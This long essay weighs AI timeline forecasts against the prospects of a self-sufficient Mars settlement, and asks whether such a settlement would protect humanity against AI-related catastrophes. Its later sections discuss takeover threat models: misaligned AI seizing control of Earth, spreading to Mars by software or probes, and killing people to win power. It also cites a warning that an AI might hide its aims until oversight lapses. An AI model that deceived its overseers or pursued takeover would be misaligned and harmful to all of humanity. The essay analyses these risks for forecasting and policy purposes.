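*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question strongly influenced the answers. The survey is also three years old. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to build a payment website from scratch by 2028,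 but coding agents can already do this.

### What the AI companies report

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 AI agents finished, on their own, 46 percent of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

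According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

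OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, not a forecast. The planned system would also work under human supervision, so it could fall well short of the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027. Even if OpenAI meets its target, the AI Futures Project's forecast could be a year or more too early.

Agents have nevertheless quickly become part of daily research. The typical OpenAI researcher used them only modestly at the start of 2026. By October, the average researcher's agents were running for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. These hours reveal little about the quality of the work. Staff complained about the agents' poor research judgment, but also told OpenAI that its coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship model. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, staff credited people with the ideas they were asked about.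 Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate.

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

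A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. His account is compatible with the October report if AI has helped Google DeepMind release models more often without making capability rise faster. Otherwise the two conflict, and the report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. The report is the best evidence against assuming that every leading company is accelerating as METR thinks Anthropic is.

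Safety problems could delay transformative AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident involving its agents. In August, it put extra restrictions on work with GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power that researchers devoted to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. But other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost, so limits on a single model may redirect research more than they delay it. An agreement covering all the leading companies could cause a much longer delay, which is why the AI Futures Project makes its 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial slowdown.

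### The case for slower change

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are about what AI will be able to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society.

Medicine is their main example. Even if AI could find a promising new drug in a day, the drug might not reach the public for years, because doctors would still have to give it to patients and watch for side effects, and regulators would have to judge the results. Kapoor and colleagues accept that this delay could shrink if computer simulations replaced some tests or governments reformed the approval process. But even with better AI, somebody would still have to validate the simulations and change the rules.

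Narayanan and Kapoor supported this argument with historical evidence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that in fields where mistakes can kill, people adopt AI decades after its invention. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

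Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current measurements show how close AI is to doing research by itself. Most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and the researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a serious problem for the 2027 forecasts because METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, while a superhuman AI researcher would also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

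If expert-beating AI arrived around 2030 and spread as slowly as electricity did, it would transform the economy around 2070. Institutional reform might bring that forward to the 2050s. If open-ended research stays difficult for AI, both expert-beating AI and the economic transformation would come later.

The argument works best for hospitals, power grids and construction. It works less well for AI research, because a company can use its own new model the day it finishes training it, and OpenAI's researchers changed how they work within months. It also applies less to harm. Regulators can hold up a vaccine for years, but neither a terrorist using AI to design a virus nor a misaligned AI would seek their approval. Slow institutions might therefore delay the benefits of AI by decades but its worst dangers by much less.

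### How the forecasts have changed

Over the past few years, the expected date of advanced AI has mostly moved earlier. In a 2022 survey by Grace and her colleagues, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. The median Metaculus forecast for general AI went from about fifty years away in 2020 to about six at the start of 2025. Settlement dates have moved later. Musk's planned first cargo landing on Mars has slipped from 2022 to 2029 at the earliest.

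The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent.

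The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. By then, the group judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the 2025 scenario.

Most of these AI dates are still in the future, whereas many of Musk's dates for Mars have passed without a landing. A forecaster who moves a date from 2029 to 2027 has been surprised by fast progress, but may still be wrong about 2027. Some earlier AI predictions failed badly. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In April 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, so he has been too optimistic about AI as well as about Mars. The recent changes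 to AI forecasts are still informative because forecasters made them in response to AI that was already doing real work, and no comparable surprise has brought an independent settlement closer.

### Three dates for transformative AI

A reasonable early date for transformative AI is 2028, with about a one in four chance that it arrives by the end of that year. That would require a superhuman AI researcher to appear in 2027 or early 2028, AI that outperforms experts to follow within months, and people to put it to work almost immediately. Governments and companies would also have to avoid any long pause. This estimate is lower than the AI Futures Project's figures suggest because those figures depend heavily on partly redacted evidence from Anthropic, and Google DeepMind measured no similar speed-up.

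The median estimate for transformative AI is **2031**. This allows for a one-year delay to OpenAI's automated researcher, which is targeted for March 2028, and another two years to improve AI's judgment in open-ended work, deal with safety problems and bring the systems into wide use.

The late date for transformative AI is **2060**, with perhaps a one in ten chance that it comes after that or never. This date is based on a scenario in which AI that outperforms experts arrives around 2030 but takes thirty years to change the economy, somewhat less time than electricity took. A long international pause, or a collapse in funding for new data centres followed by slow technical progress, could also delay transformative AI that long.

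## How likely settlement is to come first

The median estimates are 2031 for transformative AI and 2140 for a self-sufficient settlement. Both dates are uncertain, and settlement could still come first if AI takes long enough. Estimating that chance requires combining the ranges of possible dates for both.

For each year in which a settlement might become self-sufficient, multiply the chance that it does so in that year by the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by then. The sum of these products is the chance that settlement comes first. If *S* is the year of the settlement and *A* the year of transformative AI,

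P(*S* before *A*) = the sum, over all years *s*, of P(*S* = *s*) × P(*A* later than *s*).

This assumes that the two dates are independent, meaning that learning one would give no reason to change an estimate of the other. That is only roughly true, since a world war, for example, would probably delay both.

*S* also has to be the year in which people would finish the settlement without transformative AI, because a settlement built before such AI exists can't have its help. General forecasts of when people will live on Mars are a poor substitute because they include futures in which AI builds the settlement.

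### An illustration

As an illustration, suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with even odds of arriving within five years, and a self-sufficient settlement is 30 years away. The chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived halves every five years. After 30 years it has halved six times, so the settlement comes first with probability 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6 percent.

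Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is much harder to build than this, with a median wait of 50 years. The chance that settlement comes first becomes

0.8 × 2^(−30/5) + 0.2 × 2^(−30/50) = 0.0125 + 0.132, or about 14 percent.

Nearly all of that probability comes from the second term. For a settlement 100 years away, the first term is less than one in a million and the second is 0.2 × 2^(−2), or 5 percent. The table shows how the probability changes with the weight on slow AI.

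| Weight on slow AI | Settlement 30 years away | Settlement 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | About one in a million |
| 10% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 34% | 12.5% |

The chance that settlement comes first depends almost entirely on how likely AI is to take many decades. Most of the public argument about AI dates is over whether it will take two years or seven, which makes little difference here. If slow AI is given a 20 percent probability, cutting the median wait in the fast case from five years to three lowers the chance that the nearer settlement comes first only from 14 to 13 percent.

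The weight on slow AI should rise the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, because a long wait is much more likely if AI is hard to build. After ten years without it, someone who started at 20 percent would have to raise the weight to about 47 percent. If the settlement were still on schedule, it would then be 20 years away and have about a 39 percent chance of coming first. A settlement programme that looks nearly hopeless as a hedge against AI in 2026 could therefore look reasonable in 2036.

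### From illustration to estimate

The same method works with the estimated dates. On these estimates, a settlement has a 5 percent chance of being independent by 2065, 50 percent by 2140 and 75 percent by 2300, and there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI comes after 2060 or never. The calculation assumes that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2060, the median further wait is 50 years, and that settlement dates are spread evenly within each period.

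| When the settlement becomes independent | Chance of this | Average chance that AI is still absent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2065 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2065 to 2140 | 45% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 2140 to 2300 | 25% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| After 2300 or never | 25% | Under 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

The total chance that settlement comes first is about 3.5 percent. If the remaining 10 percent of the probability for AI meant that AI would never arrive, a settlement would have a 7.5 percent chance of coming first by 2300. Doubling the chance of AI after 2060 would roughly double the total, while moving the median AI date by a few years would barely change it.

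Some of that 3.5 percent covers cases in which a settlement would offer little protection, because the 2060 date allows thirty years for AI that already outperforms human experts to change the economy. A settlement completed in 2070 might come before transformative AI in the strict sense, but about forty years after AI became dangerous. The chance that a settlement is ready before AI becomes dangerous is therefore smaller, perhaps 2 percent.

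### How much weight slow AI deserves

In April 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 90 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2048, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2032?* That left about 10 percent for later dates or never. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, which is not quite the same as transformative AI, and the bets are old, but they don't suggest that 10 percent after 2060 is too low.

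Some sceptics would put far more weight on slow AI. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites surveys in which most AI experts and most superforecasters (people with unusually strong forecasting records) put AGI closer to 50 or 100 years away than to 5 or 10. It adds that AGI would require fundamental discoveries that could easily take many decades. Someone convinced by this might give slow AI a weight of 50 percent. In the illustration, a settlement 30 years away would then come first about one time in three.

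Recent experience is a reason not to rely on those surveys. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but what they expected in six months usually happened within six to eighteen. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 had been too cautious.

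But we can't tell from eighteen months of surprises what will happen by 2060. Progress can be faster than expected for years and then stall on a problem nobody knows how to solve. Todd's results are a good reason to give slow AI a weight below 50 percent, but they aren't enough to lower it to 1 percent.

### Forecasts that compare the two dates

Few forecasts directly compare the arrival of space settlement with that of transformative AI. The closest is a Manifold market on whether AGI will arrive before a human walks on Mars, which traders put at 69 percent in April 2025. A Martian settlement can't come before the first landing, so its chance of preceding AGI should be well below the remaining 31 percent.

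Even that 31 percent looks too high, because the traders were optimistic about Mars. They gave a 65 percent chance to *Will there be a crewed mission to Mars before 2040?* On Metaculus, the median date for the first landing was January 2044, as listed in October 2025 beside a question by Kostas (2022), *When will the first tourist land on Mars?*

Eric Bruylant gave a more direct judgment in a discussion on Arbital, a website where people rated claims about AI. He gave about 77 percent to the claim that off-Earth colonies are unlikely to be well enough established in time to reduce the risk from AI. Because that claim already contains the word "unlikely", his rating doesn't imply a 23 percent chance of settlement coming first. He had no model behind the number. He was more favourable to colonies than most people in the discussion, but he still did not expect AI to take long enough for one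 to be ready.

Metaculus users have also forecast settlement separately from AI. In November 2025 they gave a 40 percent chance of yes to a question by Pshyeah (2018), *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* An earlier copy of the question, *Sustainable off-Earth human colony by 2100*, showed 58 percent in October 2024. The forecast fell by almost a third in about a year, while predicted arrival dates for advanced AI mostly moved closer.

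The 40 percent estimate can't be used directly in the formula because it includes futures in which AI builds the colony. But even if people had a 40 percent chance of finishing a self-sufficient settlement by 2100 without AI's help, the chance of finishing it by then and before AI arrives would be only 3 or 4 percent, given at most a one in ten chance that AI is still absent after 2060. Being more optimistic about rockets raises this figure much less than expecting AI to arrive later.

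### When the two dates move together

A world war or a deep recession would probably delay both AI and settlement. If both were delayed by twenty years, their order would stay the same. Assuming the two timelines are independent therefore gives too much weight to futures in which AI is badly delayed while settlement stays on schedule, which overstates the chance that settlement comes first.

AI that falls short of being transformative could help people settle space. Engineers could use it to design rocket engines, search for faults in a sealed habitat or direct robots that dig tunnels before any crew arrives. The settlement dates are based on AI staying at roughly its present level. If AI improved for several more years and then stalled just short of transforming the economy, people would have better tools for building a settlement, and transformative AI would not arrive first.

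The table applies both corrections to the illustration, with 20 percent weight on slow AI. The size of each correction is a guess.

| Assumption | Settlement 30 years away | Settlement 100 years away |
|---|---|---|
| The dates are independent | 14% | 5% |
| In half of the slow-AI futures, war or depression also doubles the time to settlement | 12% | 3% |
| In all slow-AI futures, better tools cut the time to settlement by a third | 16% | 8% |

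The two corrections work in opposite directions. They matter more for the distant settlement, but even there, doubling the weight on slow AI would have a larger effect than either correction.

People who are hopeful about Mars can easily overlook that if AI is slow to develop, settlers must do without the help of advanced AI. Anyone who expects an independent city on Mars by 2050 because intelligent robots will build it can't also expect the city to come before transformative AI.

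### A technical plateau

AI might stop improving because the methods behind it stop producing gains. Developers have made much of their progress by using more computing power, and they can't increase it at the recent rate forever. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that this growth would start slowing about four years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in computing power and the number of human researchers, which would slow progress unless AI took over enough of the research to compensate.

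*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* makes a stronger version of this case, using the philosopher Toby Ord's calculations about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. Another scale-up as large as the one developers have already made would require a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, and would bring only a modest gain.

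If Ord's calculation is right, developers can't simply repeat what they have been doing. But the calculation assumes that they find no more efficient way to get the same gain, and they have other ways to improve their models. Todd lists four sources of progress: initial training on huge datasets, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to work on each answer, and building better software around them to turn them into agents. He finds that all four have kept working so far.

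Redwood Research expected AI to be able to complete month-long tasks at about the time growth in computing power slows, and thought AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. A plateau is therefore likely only if computing power runs short before AI can do much of that research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already doing a good deal of it.

A plateau would also have to last until 2065 for settlement to come first on the early date, and until 2140 on the central date. The central date is more than a century away, and the whole field of AI research is only about seventy years old. Over such a long period, researchers would have many chances to find a different method. A plateau of ten or fifteen years is plausible, but it would barely raise the chance that settlement comes first.

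### A collapse of AI investment

Investors might also lose faith in AI and stop paying for new data centres. For settlement to benefit, they would have to keep paying for rockets, or governments would have to pay instead.

That would be hard to arrange, because SpaceX, the company most likely to build a settlement, now depends on the same investors. Its shares fell in August 2026 despite strong revenue growth, as investors wondered whether it could deliver on its AI plans, according to CBS News' *Why SpaceX stock is falling despite strong revenue growth*. On 20 November they fell another 5 percent, to below their IPO price. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price*, reported that lenders had objected to Musk's plan to launch into orbit AI chips that were collateral for their loans. Shares in the rocket company Rocket Lab fell 3 percent the same day.

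One day's share prices are weak evidence of a link between AI and space settlement, but the two have a more basic connection through demand for launches. If demand for AI collapsed, Musk would lose most of his customers for orbiting data centres and much of the reason to launch Starship thousands of times a year. The American and Chinese Moon programmes use public money and might survive, but both are building outposts rather than self-sufficient settlements.

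A crash would probably not stop AI for long enough anyway. Companies would still own the chips they had bought, and researchers would remember what they had learned. AI funding fell sharply twice, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and each time it recovered within about a decade. An investment collapse could easily delay transformative AI from 2031 to 2040. For settlement to come first, the collapse would have to delay AI by at least another 25 years while leaving the rocket industry almost unaffected.

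### A long enforced pause

The remaining possibility is that people deliberately hold AI back. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the leading laboratories must slow down. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), all four of the biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk was among those who agreed.

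Governments have been less keen. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts doubted the American and Chinese presidents would agree to slow down, and the presidents have not done so since. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed the American companies' proposal as an attempt to protect their market dominance. The article is weak evidence about the companies' motives, but it gives some idea of how officials in Beijing might receive the proposal.

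The most detailed plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Each country could inspect the other's data centres, so neither would have to trust the other. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent (interview with Kokotajlo in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that inspection would solve the main problem, which is that China would want time and information to catch up, and Washington would find these concessions the hardest to make.

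Even if the two governments agreed to this plan, AI that is transformative by any reasonable definition would arrive before settlement. The plan holds back superintelligence but allows AI as capable as top human experts by the mid-2030s, when only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs.

Settlement needs a stricter and much longer pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people can develop it safely, potentially for decades. It is doubtful that governments could enforce such a ban for that long. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they broke down, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI if it had a decade or more.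 Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a small laboratory could do what now takes a data centre the size of a city.

Suppose a strict pause on AI began now and had a 50 percent chance of lasting thirty years, with the same chance of failure every year. It would have about a 40 percent chance of lasting until 2065, the early settlement date, and about a 7 percent chance of lasting until 2140. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961, but no government has given up much by obeying it. Under a pause on AI, governments would have to give up great wealth and military power for as long as it lasted.

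A longer pause in AI development would make settlement more likely to come first, but it would also make settlement less valuable as protection against AI, because researchers would have more time to learn how to make AI safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this in ten years, but they would have a better chance in fifty or a hundred. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30 percent today and halves with every twenty years of safety research. After forty years it would be 7.5 percent, so a settlement that became independent then would have only a quarter as much AI risk to guard against as one that existed today.

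The best reply is that a pause may fail without warning. A government could secretly break the agreement, or a small group could find a method that needs few chips. Kokotajlo expects a failed agreement to be especially dangerous, because companies would resume the race with ten or a hundred times the computing power they had when they stopped, unless the agreement had provided for destroying the new data centres. He also warns that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers could end the pause wrongly believing they had solved the problem.

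These are good reasons to want a settlement during a pause, but they apply only if it is already self-sufficient when the pause fails. If the agreement collapsed after 25 years, settlers on Mars would still depend on Earth for spare parts. Settlement helps most if the pause lasts long enough for the settlers to become self-sufficient but ends before anyone has learned to make AI safe. A pause of forty years might be about right for a very fast settlement programme, but on the central estimate the settlers would need more than a hundred years to reach that point.

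## What a settlement could do if the AI transition goes badly

A self-sufficient settlement has perhaps a 2 percent chance of being ready before AI becomes dangerous. If a settlement on Mars can already live without Earth when the AI transition begins, how much it could save depends on how the transition fails, because a virus, a warhead and a computer program would reach Mars in very different ways.

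| How the transition fails | Does the harm reach the settlement? | Route | Speed | Is the settlement a hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Very probably | Software sent by radio or already installed; machines sent through space | Minutes for software, months for machines | Hardly |
| AI-assisted engineered pandemic | Probably not, unless someone sends it on purpose | Infected travellers or cargo | Months | Yes |
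| Nuclear war set off by AI rivalry | Only if a warring state attacks it | Missiles or sabotage | Months for missiles | Yes, though some people on Earth would probably survive anyway |
| Permanent dictatorship | Probably | Ownership, control of software, threats of force | At once if the rulers own the settlement, otherwise years | Only if it is independent and free |
| Gradual loss of human control | Very probably | Trade, shared software, the settlers' own reliance on AI | Years or decades, in step with Earth | Hardly |

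### Natural dangers and human-made ones

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that settlement could greatly reduce natural risks, because an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are rarely why people think humanity is in great danger. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that they make up less than a thousandth of the total risk, and that much of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI.

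Thorstad doubts that settlement would help much against either AI or engineered pandemics. He asks whether a superintelligent machine could come to control all life on Earth and then find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". He also asks whether scientists who had killed everyone on Earth with a pandemic would really be unable to get the pathogen to another planet. He grants one exception, taken from Ćirković. People spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star, but humanity won't be spread that widely for many millennia.

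Thorstad asks whether settlement could end the time of perils, which would take a manyfold drop in existential risk. A settlement that halved the risk from pandemics would fail that test but still be worth having as a hedge. His two questions also have different answers, because a pathogen stays on Earth unless somebody carries it, whereas a superintelligent AI could cross space without anyone's help.

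Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that spreading to other planets protects people best when disasters strike each planet independently. He thinks disease, war and tyranny are partly correlated, so a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another already has. He calls misaligned AI "almost completely correlated", meaning that if it destroys one planet, it will probably destroy them all. Even *Security Among The Stars*, an essay in favour of settlement, lists rogue AI among the dangers that spreading to other planets does not affect.

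A Mars settlement would offer much less protection from AI if the risks to the two planets were strongly correlated. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying Earth. If Mars faced the same risk independently, the chance of losing both would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If an AI that destroyed Earth had a 95 percent chance of then destroying Mars, the chance of losing both would be 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, and the settlement would remove only a twentieth of the risk.

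### Could settlers shut AI out?

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, quotes and disputes Ord's claim. An AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it, and Rendall expects some settlers to refuse. People might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and they would have good reason to cut off contact and enforce the ban. Rendall admits that the controls would be imperfect. Twentieth-century dictatorships never managed to keep all their citizens from hearing foreign broadcasts, and a superintelligent AI might be very good at persuading settlers to listen. He suggests that settlers could use superintelligent AI to keep messages out, or that some might give up modern technology altogether. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

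A commenter on the post, titotal, replied that an AI trying to kill the settlers would not need a receiver because it could send an automated probe, which is far easier to send than a colony. Rendall answered that attacking a settlement that kept to itself would require "a strange set of motives", and that settlers who could see a probe coming from far away would probably have the advantage.

On the first point, titotal compared the settlers with the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. An AI might kill the Sentinelese to turn all available resources into computing power, and it would have the same reason to kill an isolated colony on Pluto. So anyone who believes that AI would kill every last person on Earth already accepts a motive that would also apply on other planets. On the second point, titotal argued that settlements would be easier to destroy than Earth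 because their surroundings are much less habitable. Distance would not help much, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years.

For a settlement on Mars, titotal's argument is the stronger of the two. The settlers might have months of warning, compared with about half an hour for a missile fired between continents, but they would also need a way to stop the attack. A ten-tonne block of metal arriving at 10 kilometres a second would release as much energy as 120 tonnes of TNT, and an AI in control of Earth's factories could send thousands. Even a ten-to-one defensive advantage wouldn't save one city from the industry of a whole planet, though Rendall points out that most scholars who study the balance between attack and defence on Earth think it tends to favour the defender. A commenter on *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be* likewise expected a superintelligent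 AI on Earth to have an initial advantage over one in space, partly because a cheap projectile can wreck an expensive structure.

Lasers are less of a worry. Arepo, another commenter on Rendall's post, cited an estimate that lasers stop being effective beyond about one light second against a target that can react. Mars is always at least about three light minutes from Earth. The Moon is 1.3 light seconds away, so a lunar settlement would be near the limit of that range.

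Settlers on Mars could not give up technology. Kai Williams pointed out to Rendall that people on another world would probably have to maintain technology at least as advanced as today's.

Rendall's hope that a minority would survive depends on the settlements failing for separate reasons. He imagined ten settlements in the solar system. If each had a 90 percent chance of falling, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But if a single fact determined whether all ten fell, such as whether the AI had any use for the planets they were on, that chance would be only 10 percent. The settlements' isolation also has to last. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* notes that once people had lost control, an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

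### Why an AI might or might not come to Mars

How likely an AI is to follow people to Mars depends on why it would kill them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of those 25 points. In that scenario, AI-run industry grows until it boils the oceans or takes Earth apart for materials, and people die as a by-product. The rest is split roughly equally between AI that wants people dead and AI that kills people during the takeover to win or keep power.

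A settlement could help humanity survive an AI takeover mainly if the AI killed people only to win control of Earth. An AI whose industry was consuming Earth would have little reason to spare other planets, and an AI that wanted people dead would want to kill the settlers too. But an AI fighting for control of Earth's armies and power stations might release a plague to weaken its opponents and ignore Mars. If such an AI always ignored Mars, the settlement would lower the chance that a takeover leads to human extinction from about 25 percent to about 20 percent.

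Even that AI might have a reason to follow the settlers. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if left unchecked, and that the second might become a rival to the first. Settlers with advanced chip factories would pose that threat, while those who could make only simple chips would be less dangerous to the AI and perhaps safer themselves.

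The AI might also spare everyone. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. Redwood puts the chance that it would have at least a slight motive to do so at about 85 percent, while one reader who found the reasoning sensible put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone, most probably by consuming Earth for resources.

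In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors wouldn't leave a gap for Earth unless it wanted to, even though Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares this to a man with $170 billion, who won't give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth. Mars intercepts about an eighth as much sunlight as Earth, so an AI would lose even less by sparing it, but if it had no interest in the settlers, it would still have no reason to do so. Even if it never attacked the settlement, its collectors could leave Mars dark, and the settlers would have to live on nuclear power until their fuel ran out.

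On either view, the settlement makes little difference. If AI cares slightly about people, many on Earth will probably survive as well. If it doesn't, it will probably reach Mars. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AI with a strong enough advantage could keep humanity alive on a small share of the available resources. Settlers in that position might live comfortably, but they would have no say over what happened to the rest of the solar system. That would still be an existential catastrophe, which the settlement would not have prevented.

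### Engineered pandemics

A settlement would help most against an AI-assisted pandemic. Suppose AI helped a small group design a virus that spread before causing symptoms and killed nearly everyone it infected. Airline passengers could carry it to every continent within days. It could reach Mars only on a ship that left during a launch window, and it would have to survive a six-month flight among a crew who would probably fall ill on the way. The settlers would hear of the outbreak by radio long before the ship arrived, and they could refuse to let it land.

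A group determined to kill everyone could try to get around the quarantine, as Thorstad suggests. It might hide the pathogen in cargo or recruit somebody on Mars. But each extra step could fail, and the group would have to prepare its attack on Mars before it attacked Earth, because few ships would launch afterwards. Attackers with a narrower aim, such as bringing down one government, would have no reason to infect Mars. If the virus escaped from a laboratory by accident, nobody would be trying to send it there.

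RAND Corporation researchers also found pandemics to be a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change, which they considered unlikely to cause extinction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considers it possible but extremely difficult for AI to cause human extinction.

To protect against this danger, a base might not have to be self-sufficient. Arepo argued in a comment on Rendall's post that a colony offers some security if it can outlast a disaster on Earth and then get people home. A pandemic would leave farms, mines and factories standing, so the crew of an outpost with a few years' supplies and a fuelled ship could in principle resettle Earth. They would have to land without help from the ground, avoid any remaining infection and be numerous enough to rebuild a population. Such an outpost would be a poor substitute for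 a self-sufficient settlement, but people could build it many decades sooner.

Shelters on Earth could do much the same job. A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* guessed that very good shelters would be "wildly cheaper and easier" than settlements and offer most of the same benefits. Another commenter replied that people on Earth are bad at keeping places sealed. A resident who left a vent open could expose a whole bunker to infection, and nobody might notice until it was too late. On another planet, a serious mistake would soon kill people, and the survivors would have to correct it. That is an advantage of living in space, but shelter operators could get some of it by testing the seals regularly, at a tiny fraction of what a settlement would cost.

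### Nuclear war

Rivalry over AI could start a nuclear war if, for example, one state attacked another's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence first. Some strategists want states to threaten this kind of sabotage as a deterrent, a policy known as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* quotes a critic who thinks this would be less stable than Cold War nuclear deterrence, because it would involve more competitors, who could more easily misread each other.

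Fallout and the smoke from burning cities would stay on Earth. A state could fire missiles at Mars, but they would arrive months later, probably after the war was over. Rendall's argument about motives is more convincing here than it is for AI. He observes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight because they have so little to do with each other, and distant settlements might stay out of Earth's wars for the same reason. The political scientist Daniel Deudney is less hopeful. He compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", and thinks giant lasers might eventually make attacks across the inner solar system almost as quick as missile strikes on Earth.

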